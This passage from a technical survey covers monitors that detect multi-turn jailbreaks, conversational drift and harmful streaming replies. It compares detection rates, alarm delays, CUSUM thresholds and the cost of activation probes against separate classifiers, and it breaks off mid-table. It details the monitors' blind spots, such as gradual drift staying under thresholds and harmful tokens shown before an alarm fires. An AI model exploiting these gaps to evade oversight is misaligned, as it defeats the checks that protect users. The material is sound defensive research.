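where cₜ is a proposed new value, computed from the message and the old memory, and zₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the old value to replace. Suppose the memory starts at 0, every message proposes 0.8, and z is always 0.25. The memory then goes to 0.2, 0.35, 0.46 and 0.55 over four turns, so a persistent signal builds up where an average would have stayed level. In the real network z and c change with every message, and the network learns from its training data how to set them.

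Because the memory has a fixed size, the work per turn does not grow as the conversation gets longer. Albrethsen measured 19 milliseconds per turn on both an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and the much smaller T4. On an ordinary processor, each turn took 474 milliseconds. The monitor needs 2 GB of graphics memory.

The test set had 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 harmless conversations. DeepContext caught 83% of the attacks with a precision of 86%, for an F1 of 0.84, which implies a false positive rate of about 3.5%. The best of the nine rival monitors had an F1 of 0.67. DeepContext raised its alarms after 4.24 turns on average, in attacks with a median length of seven turns. The test did not record when the first harmful turn occurred, so the lead time is unknown.

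Access to the history was not enough by itself. None of the four language models that Albrethsen tested as monitors did better with the full conversation than with only the last five turns. Llama Guard 4 did worse, scoring 0.42 with the full conversation and 0.51 with the last five turns. Albrethsen argues that a long harmless preamble dilutes the signs of an attack.

It is less clear that the memory explains DeepContext's lead. Highflame trained the monitor on 437,058 conversational sequences, most of them unpublished. Some test conversations came from the same collections as the training data, though they were different samples. The other monitors had no such training. DeepContext also came first on a benchmark of single messages, where memory can't help because there are no earlier turns, with an F1 of 0.98 against 0.88 for the runner-up. Its training probably accounts for part of its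 lead on long conversations too.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test than DeepContext. Its text classifier converts each turn into an embedding, then uses attention to relate the turns to one another and to draw on particular words. A version trained on the same data that simply averaged the turn embeddings detected 75.6% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 4.6%. With attention, detection rose to 92.1% and the false positive rate fell to 2.8%. Claude Opus 4.7, when asked to judge the same conversations, caught 78.3% of attacks.

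Tracking only the user's messages is risky for a drift monitor because the drift is in the model's behaviour. The choice is more defensible given Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest user message predicts much of the model's position on the Assistant Axis. However, DeepContext would treat the electrician's conversation the same way whether the assistant had encouraged him or gently disagreed, unless his replies reflected the difference.

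### Catching a change of subject mid-response

Kulkarni's probe and DeepContext both produce one score per user message, so neither can catch a reply that starts on the assigned subject and leaves it halfway through. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) describes TopicScope, a probe built to catch such replies by labeling the topic of each token as the model writes it. The paper's example is a telecom company's billing assistant, which should discuss invoices and refunds but not give legal advice.

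TopicScope first passes the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one token. Many of these features respond to a single recognisable concept. In the two small models studied, Gemma 3 1B and 4B, each of the ten layers used has 16,384 features. The most compact version of TopicScope keeps 150 per layer, or 1,500 numbers per token. A small network uses these numbers from the current and earlier tokens to assign one of seven topics, including legal, financial and customer service.

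Training such a probe on text that the model is still writing would be awkward, because nobody has labelled that text. Mallagundla and Patel instead trained their probe on 10,000 finished pairs of prompts and responses written by GPT-5.6 Luna, with the topic of each passage marked. Most pairs covered several topics. They then ran the probe unchanged while Gemma wrote its own replies. They could do this because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations are essentially the same whether the model reads the token during prefill or writes it during decoding.

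On test responses by GPT-5.6 Luna, the versions that chose features using topic labels had an average F1 of about 95–97%. Feeding the raw activations to the same networks worked about as well, so the sparse autoencoder is not necessary for accuracy, but it allows the probe to be several times smaller.

Gemma's own replies had no labels, so the researchers could only check whether the probe assigned each token to a topic that the prompt had asked about. It did so for 90–98% of tokens with every method of choosing features except the crudest. This check does not show whether the probe places a change of topic at the right token, which a mid-response alarm depends on.

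An operator could list the permitted topics and stop a reply after, say, 20 consecutive tokens on other topics. But TopicScope has to give every token one of seven labels, none of which means "something else". When Mallagundla and Patel inserted jokes and small talk into responses, the probe mostly labelled them as general news. Its confidence usually dropped on the inserted text, which could serve as a warning, but one version of the probe was almost as confident there as on the original text. A bank's chatbot that began giving relationship advice would cause the same problem. The researchers suggest adding an off-topic label.

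TopicScope does not yet follow drift over a conversation, because its training and test data consisted of single replies. An operator could record the share of off-topic tokens in each reply and look for a rise over several turns, but the study did not test this.

### Do activations reveal anything the text does not?

In principle, a model's activations cannot reveal anything about drift that couldn't be worked out from the text, because the model computes them from the text, including the system prompt. Anyone with the same text and a copy of the model could recompute them. The practical question is whether a small classifier can find drift more easily in activations than in a text embedding.

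Kulkarni argues that it can, because text shows only that a conversation touches on a sensitive subject, while activations show that somebody is steering the model. To support this, Kulkarni trained a text classifier on the same conversations as the probes. It used word counts that give less weight to common words, a method known as TF-IDF. The comparison favoured the probes:

| Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
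|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 95.1% | 58.6% |
| Word counts with trajectory features from text | 93.8% | 46.3% |
| Activation probes on four models | 85–89% | 2–4% |

The gap is large, but word counts discard word order and are among the weakest ways to represent text. A fair test would use a modern embedding for the text-based method and compare false positive rates at the same detection rate. Kulkarni discusses DeepContext as the closest rival but did not run it on these conversations.

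Hu and colleagues' result gives reason to doubt that the activations were essential. Their text-only classifier gained 16.5 percentage points from relating turns to one another instead of averaging them, while Kulkarni gained 17.6 by adding trajectory features to activations. The two gains are not strictly comparable because the starting points differ, but trajectory information evidently helps a text-only classifier too. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that also uses no activations, and its F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.68 when the researchers removed its trajectory features.

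Outside drift detection, comparisons of probes with text classifiers give mixed results. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested whether classifiers could tell from a multi-turn agent session if a file was locked. Probes on Qwen3-8B had no clear advantage over classifiers using word counts from the same transcript, and both were much less accurate five turns after the session last stated the answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested single queries with deliberately misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, against about 62% for text classifiers, including one that used sentence embeddings. The second test is closer to a gradual attack, in which the words look innocent.

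How well a probe works may also depend on when it takes its input. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that probes beat a word-count classifier only modestly when applied before the model reasoned about its answer, and substantially when applied afterwards. The classifier used only the prompt, so part of the later advantage may come from the reasoning text. Kulkarni's probe takes activations before the reply, when the advantage in *Why2Speak* was small.

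*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models anticipate events in stories, shows how to compare probes and text classifiers fairly. It gives both the same stories, cuts the text off at the exact character where the activation was taken, fits both in the same way, and uses a 3,072-dimensional text embedding so that the two inputs are closer in size. None of the three drift-related detectors has been tested this way. DeepContext's evaluation includes no activations, and TopicScope's includes no text classifier. Until someone runs such a test, operators without access to a model's activations have little reason to think they can't detect drift well.

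### Deliberate attacks and ordinary drift

DeepContext, Kulkarni's probe, and the classifier from Hu and colleagues were all trained on deliberate attacks. The responses in TopicScope's training data change topic because of instructions in the prompt, so the data contains neither attacks nor unforced drift.

This matters most for Kulkarni's explanation of why detection works. An attacker steers the conversation towards a goal, but the electrician had no plan. His conversation stayed close to one subject, so its path through activation space might have been short. Kulkarni's tests do not examine conversations like his separately.

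Some methods, such as Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis, use no attack data. *Conversational Context Classification* (2026) trains a detector only on the activations of turns that stay in context. The detector learns a boundary around those activations and flags any turn that falls outside it.

*DialFork* (2026) applies a similar idea to text, for dialogues that should follow a procedure. It clusters turns by their embeddings, learns which clusters usually follow which, and calculates how improbable each new turn is. One version raises an alarm when the improbability rises by more than a set amount from one turn to the next. That rule suits detecting sudden departures, but it could miss gradual drift if each rise stays below the limit.

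*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* proposes a running score for tasks in which a model slowly departs from what the user wanted, even though each step looks correct. The score can never fall, so, like cumulative drift, it would not show a recovery. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) leaves the judgement to the user. It calculates scores for six traits, such as empathy, from the model's activations after every turn and plots them in a panel beside the chat.

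Researchers have also begun to label unforced drift turn by turn, which is the kind of data a trained detector would need. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports drift labels on 455 of 4,338 assistant turns, spread across 160 of 449 sessions with a care assistant. Drift was rare at the start of most types of session and most common in the later middle. In sessions about physical wellness, it rose from 3% of assistant turns in the first tenth of the conversation to 38% in the seventh.

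## How soon can a monitor raise the alarm?

Detection delay is the gap between the start of drift or harm and the alarm. It is counted in whole turns for a monitor that follows a conversation from turn to turn, and in tokens and fractions of a second within a single reply. Most timings come from monitors that check for harmful answers to single prompts. These timings are good evidence of how fast a monitor can run, but weaker evidence of how soon it would detect drift.

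### Where the time goes

Suppose a chatbot writes 50 tokens a second, or one every 20 milliseconds, and a reply turns harmful partway through. Four things take time before the harmful text stops:

1. The monitor waits for enough text. A monitor that scores every token waits 20 milliseconds, and one that scores 20-token sentences waits up to 0.4 seconds. A post-hoc check of a 600-token answer can't start until the answer is complete, after 12 seconds.
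2. The monitor computes a score. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, timed their separate classifiers at 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per token on Nvidia H100 graphics processors. SentGuard, the sentence-level monitor that Yu and colleagues built, takes 36 milliseconds per check.
3. The monitor may smooth its scores over several tokens, so that one odd word does not set off the alarm.
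4. The system acts on the alarm. If the instruction to stop takes 100 milliseconds to arrive, the model writes five more tokens.

Smoothing can cost more than the computation. One simple method is a moving average that gives each new score s a weight of 0.1:

mₜ = 0.9 mₜ₋₁ + 0.1 sₜ

If the raw score jumps from 0 to 1 when the harm begins, the average after n harmful tokens is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.794 after 15 tokens and 0.815 after 16. A monitor with its threshold at 0.8 therefore raises the alarm on the sixteenth harmful token, about a third of a second after the harm began. If the raw score rises only to 0.75, the average stays below 0.8 and the monitor doesn't raise the alarm at all.

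A slow monitor also lets tokens through while it computes. Let r be the time it needs for a decision and g the time per output token, meaning the average wait for each new token once a reply has begun. Kavumba and colleagues estimate the number of extra tokens that reach the user as

max(0, ⌈r / g⌉ − 1),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. At 50 tokens a second g is 20 milliseconds, so a 9.5-millisecond monitor lets no extra tokens through and a 50-millisecond monitor lets through two. The formula covers a single decision. A monitor that needed 50 milliseconds for every token would also fall further behind as the reply went on, unless it scored several tokens at once.

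### Delay the user feels and text the user has seen

Operators can make up for a slow monitor by holding text back, but then the user waits. They can instead show text as the model writes it and accept some *exposure*, the harmful content that reaches the user before the system stops it. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) defines exposure for video as the number of harmful frames a viewer has already seen when the monitor acts. The same measure works for text if tokens are counted instead of frames.

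Take a 600-token answer that is harmless for 200 tokens and harmful from then on. At 50 tokens a second, with 20-token sentences, the choices look like this:

| Arrangement | Harmful tokens shown | Added wait before the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc check, text shown as written | 400 | none |
| Post-hoc check, whole answer held back | 0 | about 12 seconds |
| Check of every token with the moving average, text shown as written | 16 | none |
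| Check of every sentence, one sentence held back | 0 | about 0.4 seconds |

The benefit of holding back one sentence, shown in the last row, depends on the monitor recognising the first harmful sentence as soon as it is complete. If the monitor needs a second sentence to detect the harm, the first will already have been sent, because the buffer only makes up for the time a check takes.

Yu and colleagues estimated the delay such a buffer adds by replaying replies, which averaged 160 tokens, in 16 short chunks. When the model paused for each 36-millisecond check, a reply took 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds longer to finish. When it wrote the next chunk during the check, only the last check added time, so the delay fell to 36 milliseconds. This works as long as a chunk takes longer to write than to check. At 320 tokens a second, a ten-token chunk takes only 31 milliseconds to write, so the delay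 rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

### When does a reply become harmful?

To learn when to stop a reply, a monitor needs training examples that mark where the harm begins. Most safety datasets have only one label for each complete reply, so a 600-token reply gets the same "harmful" label whether the harm begins at token 1 or token 590.

Both obvious workarounds have drawbacks. Developers could copy the label to every token, but then innocent openings such as "I" or "The" count as harmful, as they do with Kulkarni's whole-conversation labels. They could instead train on the last token alone, but Li and colleagues, who built the probe Kelp, argue that this teaches a monitor to be right only at the end and leaves its earlier scores unstable.

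SentGuard flagged harmful replies much earlier when Yu and colleagues trained it on partial replies with their own labels as well as complete replies. By the first sentence, it flagged 83.5% of the harmful replies in WildGuardTest, a public test set, compared with 53.9% when it was trained only on complete replies.

A monitor can also learn to ignore the reply. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) found that 97.8% of the 144,721 harmful replies in their first training set were harmful from the first token. A monitor trained on such data can do well by judging only the prompt. To test for this, they gave the monitor pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful, and it got both right in only 13.9% of pairs. Such a monitor looks fast because it raises the alarm at the first token, but it would also stop a refusal to a harmful prompt at the first token.

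Lenin and colleagues then trained it further on 106,043 new replies. About half of the harmful replies started out safe and turned harmful at a known point. Across six English benchmarks, average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6 and false positives fell by 38%.

Researchers disagree about when harm usually begins. Li and colleagues used a language model to find the first harmful word in each reply and reported that only 1.25% of their sample had one in the first ten tokens. The disagreement is probably due partly to which models wrote the replies. Lenin and colleagues got their compliant harmful answers from models with weakened safety training, which tend to start answering at once, whereas Kelp's data came from ordinary chat models, which often begin with a disclaimer. Definitions of where harm begins also differ, since a harmful passage may open with several innocent words. A monitor tuned on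 one kind of reply may therefore raise the alarm too early or too late on the other.

### How early the streaming monitors intervene

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard reads both the user's prompt and the reply, and labels each token of the reply safe, unsafe or controversial. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses "controversial" for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the operator's policy. The developers had to estimate where the harm began in their training replies. According to Lenin and colleagues, the developers cut each harmful reply off at every possible point and had a model write several continuations from there. They took the earliest point from which most continuations were unsafe, and had a language model confirm it. The monitor raises an alarm only after it labels two tokens in a row unsafe, which delays the alarm by one token.

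Kavumba and colleagues also sampled continuations, but used them to train their monitor, StreamGuard, to forecast harm. For example, "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but most continuations of it would. For each partial reply, they sampled 16 continuations, four from each of four models, had a safety classifier score each one between 0 and 1, and used the average as the training target. If 12 continuations score 1 and four score 0, the target is 0.75. StreamGuard learns to predict this number from the prompt and the partial reply, so it does not have to generate continuations while a user waits.

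The main timing test compared StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard, both with 8 billion parameters, on 813 harmful replies in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm begins. An alarm counted as on time if it came by the end of that sentence. StreamGuard was on time in 92.6% of replies, was late in 2.5% and raised no alarm in 4.9%. Qwen3Guard was on time in 89.9%, was late in 2.2% and raised no alarm in 7.9%.

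This test can't show whether StreamGuard looks ahead. The marked sentence came first in 91% of the replies, and every reply was harmful, so a monitor that flagged every first token would have scored 100%. StreamGuard flagged 4.5% of a separate set of harmless replies that share vocabulary with harmful requests, which is evidence that it doesn't raise alarms indiscriminately.

How readily the monitor raised an alarm also depended on how Kavumba and colleagues combined the 16 scores. Using the worst continuation as the target instead of the average raised on-time alarms to 95.1% and false positives to 6.8%. Using the mildest continuation lowered them to 82.5% and 4.1%.

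SentGuard receives the prompt and all the sentences completed so far. Yu and colleagues trained it on 62,000 full and partial conversations, with a label for each partial reply and more samples from around the sentence where the harm first appears. Averaged over five benchmarks, it flagged 90.5% of harmful replies within the first two sentences, with a false positive rate of 7.4%. On the same benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter streaming version of Qwen3Guard flagged 69.6% within two sentences, with a false positive rate of 9.3%.

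Yu and colleagues count sentences from the start of the reply, so a monitor that flags the exact sentence where a reply turns harmful, say the fifth, counts as slower than one that guesses from the prompt. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports similar speed for another sentence-by-sentence monitor, which interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers and typically stopped them 7% of the way through. The monitor's developers chose the threshold used for these results to intercept harm early rather than to keep false positives low.

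Li and colleagues had only one label per reply when they trained Kelp, whose memory is gated like DeepContext's. They therefore assumed that the first ten tokens of every reply should score as harmless, the last ten should match the reply's label, and the score in between should change smoothly and rarely fall. This assumption suits a reply that opens with a disclaimer and then becomes harmful, but it trains the probe to respond late when a reply is harmful from the first word.

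Kelp adds only about 0.4 milliseconds of computing time per token. Writing 1,024 tokens took 23.10 seconds with it and 22.68 without. The F1 scores in its evaluation measure whether it catches a harmful reply at any point, not how many harmful tokens appear before it raises the alarm. A more informative end-to-end test used Qwen3-8B as the watched model. Without a monitor, 16.5% of responses were harmful, compared with 2.0% when any flagged token led to a refusal.

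*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second check to Qwen3Guard's smallest streaming version. When the token-level monitor flags something, a copy of it with extra training predicts how the reply will continue, reasons about the whole and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the reply only if both verdicts are "unsafe". This helps with phrases such as "how to overdose", which may turn out to be part of advice on prevention. The training data consists of token labels from a larger Qwen3Guard, plus predictions and reasoning written by GPT-4o.

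With GPT-4o as the monitored model, refusals of sensitive but harmless requests fell from 28.4% under the original monitor to 7.2%. The second check accounts for nearly all of that drop, since the rate was 28.7% without it. It also let slightly more attacks through, 12.5% against 12.0%. Wang and colleagues run the second check while the reply continues, which keeps the total running time close to that of the original monitor but means more of a harmful reply can appear before it is stopped. If the second check takes half a second, a chatbot that writes 50 tokens a second produces another 25 before the verdict.

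| Monitor | Input | Training labels | How early | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | text, at every token | estimated first unsafe token | 89.9% by the end of the first harmful sentence | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard | text, at every token | average harm of 16 continuations | 92.6% by the end of the first harmful sentence | 4.5% |
| SentGuard | text, at every sentence | one label per partial reply | 90.5% within the reply's first two sentences | 7.4% |
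| Kelp | activations, at every token | one label per complete reply | 0.4 milliseconds of computing per token | 3.6% |
| FreoStream | text, at every token, and a predicted continuation | token labels and written reasoning | after a second check | 7.2% |

Only the first two rows come from the same tests. The false positive rates depend heavily on the test material. Qwen3Guard's smallest streaming version flagged 7.1% of harmless replies in the tests of Kavumba and colleagues, while Wang and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 28.4% for the same model on requests chosen to sound dangerous.

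### The price of a faster alarm

Statisticians studied this trade-off long before language models existed, under the name *sequential change detection*. Observations arrive one at a time, their distribution changes at an unknown moment, and a rule has to detect the change quickly without raising too many false alarms. The best-known rule is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which Page introduced in 1954. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) credits Moustakides with proving in 1986 that CUSUM is optimal for the worst-case delay when the distributions before and after the change are known.

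A simple version takes each score x, subtracts a reference value k, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

The alarm goes off when the total, S, reaches a threshold h. The reference value lies between the typical scores before and after the change, so S tends to fall back to zero before the change and climb after it.

Suppose a monitor gives each turn of a conversation a drift score. Ordinary turns usually score about 0.2 and drifting turns about 0.6, so k is 0.4. Drift begins at turn 6:

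| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score x | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Total S | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With h at 0.5, the alarm comes at turn 9, three turns after the drift began. Lowering h to 0.25 would catch the drift at turn 7 but also raise a false alarm at turn 2. Raising it to 0.8 would delay the alarm to turn 10. A threshold on single scores could not have caught the drift without also flagging the harmless turn 2, because no drifting turn scores higher than turn 2. The total also falls when a conversation recovers, unlike Kulkarni's cumulative drift.

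In the full version of CUSUM, each observation adds the logarithm of a ratio, the score's probability after the change divided by its probability before. If a score is three times as probable in a drifting turn, it adds log 3, or about 1.1. The delay is roughly h / D, where D is the average amount each observation adds after the change. The average wait for a false alarm is at least eʰ observations. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when a model has reasoned for long enough, accordingly sets h to the logarithm of the desired wait.

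If D is 1.5 per turn, an operator who accepts one false alarm every 100 turns needs h = log 100 ≈ 4.6, which gives a delay of about three turns. Raising h to about 9.2 makes false alarms a hundred times rarer, at one every 10,000 turns, and only doubles the delay to about six turns.

In practice, detectors are slower than the theoretical minimum. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied quickest-detection theory to finding the point where a model starts making things up. With an average of one false alarm per 100 truthful tokens, the theory gives a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens. The best detector took an average of 11.5 tokens, counting only the 24% of cases it caught. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the figure was 56 to 66 tokens. That false alarm rate would also be intolerable in a chatbot, since a 300-token reply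 would contain about three false alarms.

In the same experiment, the detector was slower when it was set to raise fewer false alarms. Among the cases it caught, it took 9.0 tokens to raise the alarm with a false alarm every 50 tokens, 11.5 with one every 100 and 13.3 with one every 200. A simple linear detector took 30.8 tokens. Most of the improvement came from better scores for individual tokens, and adding the scores up saved only about 4.5 tokens. This suggests improving the token scores first when building a drift monitor, although drift builds up over much longer stretches than the hallucinated passages in that data, which averaged about 11 tokens.

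### Repeated checks in a long conversation

If each check of harmless text has a probability p of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Consider a harmless conversation with 30 replies of 300 tokens each, again in 20-token sentences:

| The monitor checks | Number of checks | Chance of a false alarm if p is 0.1% | p needed to keep that chance at 1% |
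|---|---|---|---|
| every reply | 30 | 3% | 1 in 3,000 |
| every sentence | 450 | 36% | 1 in 45,000 |
| every token | 9,000 | over 99.9% | 1 in 900,000 |

A false positive rate per reply can therefore understate the chance of a false alarm over a whole conversation. At SentGuard's rate of 7.4%, a 12-turn conversation would have a 60% chance of at least one. The rate should be much lower for ordinary replies, because the benchmarks are full of sensitive subjects, but even at 1% per reply the chance would be 11%.

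Kelp shows how much it matters that errors tend to coincide. Li and colleagues' probe flagged 1.97% of harmless replies in one test set when they used only the final token's score, and 3.57% when a single flagged token anywhere was enough. The rate less than doubled despite hundreds of extra chances for a false alarm, partly because they had trained the probe to change its score smoothly. Errors may also cluster by conversation. A nurse who discusses overdoses for an hour could set off the alarm repeatedly, while most other users never do.

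A monitor that requires two unsafe tokens in a row filters out isolated spikes, but it can never flag a one-token answer. Lenin and colleagues' monitor avoids this problem by raising an alarm after either two consecutive tokens that score at least 0.70 or a single token that scores at least 0.975.

The safest way to set a threshold is to run the monitor over complete harmless conversations and count how many it flags, which doesn't require assuming that successive scores are independent. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding*, did this for a monitor of repetitive or confused reasoning in mathematics. It scores 64-token windows that each overlap the previous one by half, so the scores are not independent and the usual CUSUM guarantee does not apply. They chose a threshold of 11.4, at which 3 of 62 healthy runs raised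 an alarm.

Sixty-two runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%. Ettifouri and colleagues also had to raise the threshold to 47.7 for a harder set of problems to keep the rate of alarms about the same. An operator who moves a drift monitor from customer service to companionship should likewise expect to recalibrate it.

### Slow drift and sudden harm

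When drift takes several turns, most delays within a reply hardly matter. A user needs a minute or two to read a 600-token answer and write back, so a post-hoc check can finish before the next turn whether it takes 36 milliseconds or five seconds. The time to an alarm depends mainly on how many turns of evidence the monitor needs. In the CUSUM example it needed three, and faster hardware would not have reduced that number. A coding agent is an exception because it can take many steps without waiting for a person, so a check that runs only between turns may come after all of them.

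When a harmful answer comes suddenly, every part of the delay matters, but how much it matters depends on the kind of harm. Sixteen tokens of smoothing let through about a dozen words, which are probably useless to an attacker if they are the start of a long technical procedure. In the electrician's conversation, the harmful part of the reply on turn twelve could have been its first word, "yes". A monitor that shows text as the model writes it would then have been too late, however quickly it computed its scores. To stop him from seeing that word, the operator would have had to hold back the first sentence or check the conversation before the reply began.

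## What does each kind of monitor cost to run?

The cost of each check limits how often an operator can check a conversation. For a separate classifier, the main cost is computation. Each parameter of a language model takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. This rough estimate leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the conversation.

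A linear probe on L layers of width d needs about 2Ld operations per token. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers needs 377 thousand operations per token, while a small separate classifier, Gemma 3 4B, needs 8 billion. They describe the computation added by the probe as "effectively zero".

The figure for the probe assumes 46 layers of width 4,096, which appears to be a mistake. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) lists 62 layers of width 5,376 for Gemma 3 27B, so the probe would need 2 × 62 × 5,376 ≈ 667 thousand operations. The layer count may have come from the older Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers according to *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025). The correction makes little difference, because the classifier still needs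 about 12,000 times as many operations as the probe. Gemma 3 27B needs about 54 billion operations per token, so the classifier adds roughly 15% to the computation and the probe about 0.001%.

Probes that use sparse autoencoders need more computation. TopicScope, Mallagundla and Patel's topic probe, can draw on autoencoder features from Gemma 3 4B, whose width is 2,560. Computing all of these features would take 10 × 2 × 16,384 × 2,560 ≈ 840 million operations per token, about a tenth of the operations the model itself uses. Computing only the features that the probe's most compact version keeps would take under 8 million.

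### Reading the same conversation again

Costs per token understate what a separate classifier does, because it may process the same tokens many times. Suppose a conversation has 20 turns of 500 tokens, counting both the user's message and the reply. A classifier that starts afresh on each turn processes 500 tokens on the first turn, 1,000 on the second and 10,000 on the last, for a total of

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 500 × 210 = 105,000 tokens.

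If the classifier keeps its own KV cache between turns, it processes each token once, or 10,000 tokens in all. Without the cache, it processes (n + 1) / 2 times as many tokens over n turns, which is 10.5 times as many here and 50.5 times as many over 100 turns.

Without a cache, a small classifier can need more computation than the model it monitors. For this conversation, Gemma 3 4B would need 105,000 × 8 billion = 840 trillion operations as a classifier without a cache, while Gemma 3 27B, the monitored model, needs 540 trillion with one. A cache would reduce the classifier's total to 80 trillion.

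Caching matters even more when the classifier checks a reply during generation. Suppose the last reply has 300 tokens and the classifier checks it after every 20. Without caching, it would process about 148,000 tokens for that one reply, more than it needed for a single check on each of the 20 turns. Cunningham and colleagues rely on caching to run their exchange classifier during generation. Even so, it used about 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced, because a larger model now processed the replies.

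Operators who rent a model as their classifier save less from caching, because providers charge for reading the cache. *Cache-Aware Prompt Compression* (2026) confirmed from actual bills that Anthropic charged $3.00 per million input tokens, $3.75 per million for writing tokens to a five-minute cache and $0.30 per million for reading them back. At those prices, and leaving out the classifier's instructions and answers, the 20 turns would cost:

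- 105,000 × $3.00 per million ≈ 32 cents without a cache;
- 10,000 × $3.75 per million + 95,000 × $0.30 per million ≈ 7 cents with one.

If the user always paused long enough for the cache to expire, the operator would pay to write the whole conversation to the cache again on every turn. That would cost 39 cents, more than using no cache.

A cache also works only if the beginning of the text stays exactly the same. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) explains that vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, divides the text into blocks and computes each block's identifier from its tokens and the previous block's identifier. If an early token changes, so do all the identifiers that follow, and the server has to process that text again.

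Albrethsen found that language models judged conversations no better with the full history than with the last five turns, so an operator might send the classifier only those five. The classifier would then process 45,000 tokens over the conversation, compared with 10,000 for the full history with a cache. This is because from the sixth turn onwards, each new turn pushes out the oldest one, which changes the beginning of the text and prevents the classifier from reusing the cache. The shorter window may still be worth it for a classifier that becomes less accurate on long texts, as Llama Guard 4 did.

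Albrethsen's own monitor, DeepContext, avoids the problem because it processes each message only once.

Self-monitoring can take more computation than running a separate classifier, even though the model already has the conversation in its cache and only has to process a question about it and write a verdict. If the question and verdict are 50 tokens each, a check by a 27-billion-parameter model takes 100 × 54 billion = 5.4 trillion operations. A 4-billion-parameter classifier that has cached the earlier turns takes only 4 trillion to process a new 500-token turn. At 50 tokens a second, the verdict also takes a second to write.

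### Why ordinary hooks slow a server down

The count of 667 thousand operations excludes retrieving the activations, which can use far more resources than the probe's own arithmetic.

To produce one token, a graphics processor (GPU) runs a long series of small programs called kernels. The server's main processor (CPU) normally starts them one at a time, and when few users are connected, the GPU may spend much of its time waiting for the next one. Serving programs therefore use *CUDA graphs*, which record the whole series once, with fixed memory addresses, and replay it for each token without the CPU having to start each kernel.

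Researchers usually read activations with a *hook*, a Python function that runs whenever a chosen layer finishes. Python runs on the CPU, so the hook can't run while the GPU replays a recorded CUDA graph. The server therefore has to turn CUDA graphs off, which slows down every conversation it is handling.

Many hooks then copy the activations to the server's main memory, and the GPU waits for the copy to finish. At two bytes per number, the activations in Gemma 3 27B take up about 667 kilobytes for one token and 6.7 gigabytes for a 10,000-token conversation.

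Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, measured this overhead on an Nvidia H100 with three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. One tool they tested was vLLM Hook, an IBM Research plug-in that Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM Hook v0*, present as a way to make vLLM's internal states programmable. When vLLM Hook copied every layer's activations, the time per output token increased 5–8-fold, even at one request per second. The median wait for the first token rose from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252 milliseconds.

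Waiting for activations to be copied mainly slows prefill, while losing the CUDA graph mainly slows decoding. In a smaller test with Qwen3 1.7B, a method that kept the computation fast but waited for each copy made prefill take 106% longer and decoding 11% longer, presumably because prefill produces activations for many tokens at once. A second method, which copied in the background but lost the CUDA graph, made prefill take 22% longer and decoding 64% longer. Waiting for copies is therefore a bigger problem for a monitor that scores the user's message before the reply, and losing the graph is a bigger problem for one that scores every token of the reply.

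DMI-Lib, built by Yu, Xiong and colleagues, largely avoids both problems. It replaces the hook with a GPU operation that becomes part of the recorded graph and copies activations into a reserved buffer on the GPU. The CPU empties the buffer while the model continues. At up to 16 requests per second, this added less than 10% to the time per output token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the time rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds.

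*ProbeX*, one developer's GitHub repository, reports a similar gap for a single probe. It uses *vLLM-Lens* as the comparison, a plug-in whose ordinary hooks require CUDA graphs to be off. With one request at a time, turning the graphs off added 194% to the time per output token on vLLM and 76% on SGLang, another serving program. An operation recorded inside the graph added about 0%.

| Tool | What it did | Time per output token, as a multiple of normal |
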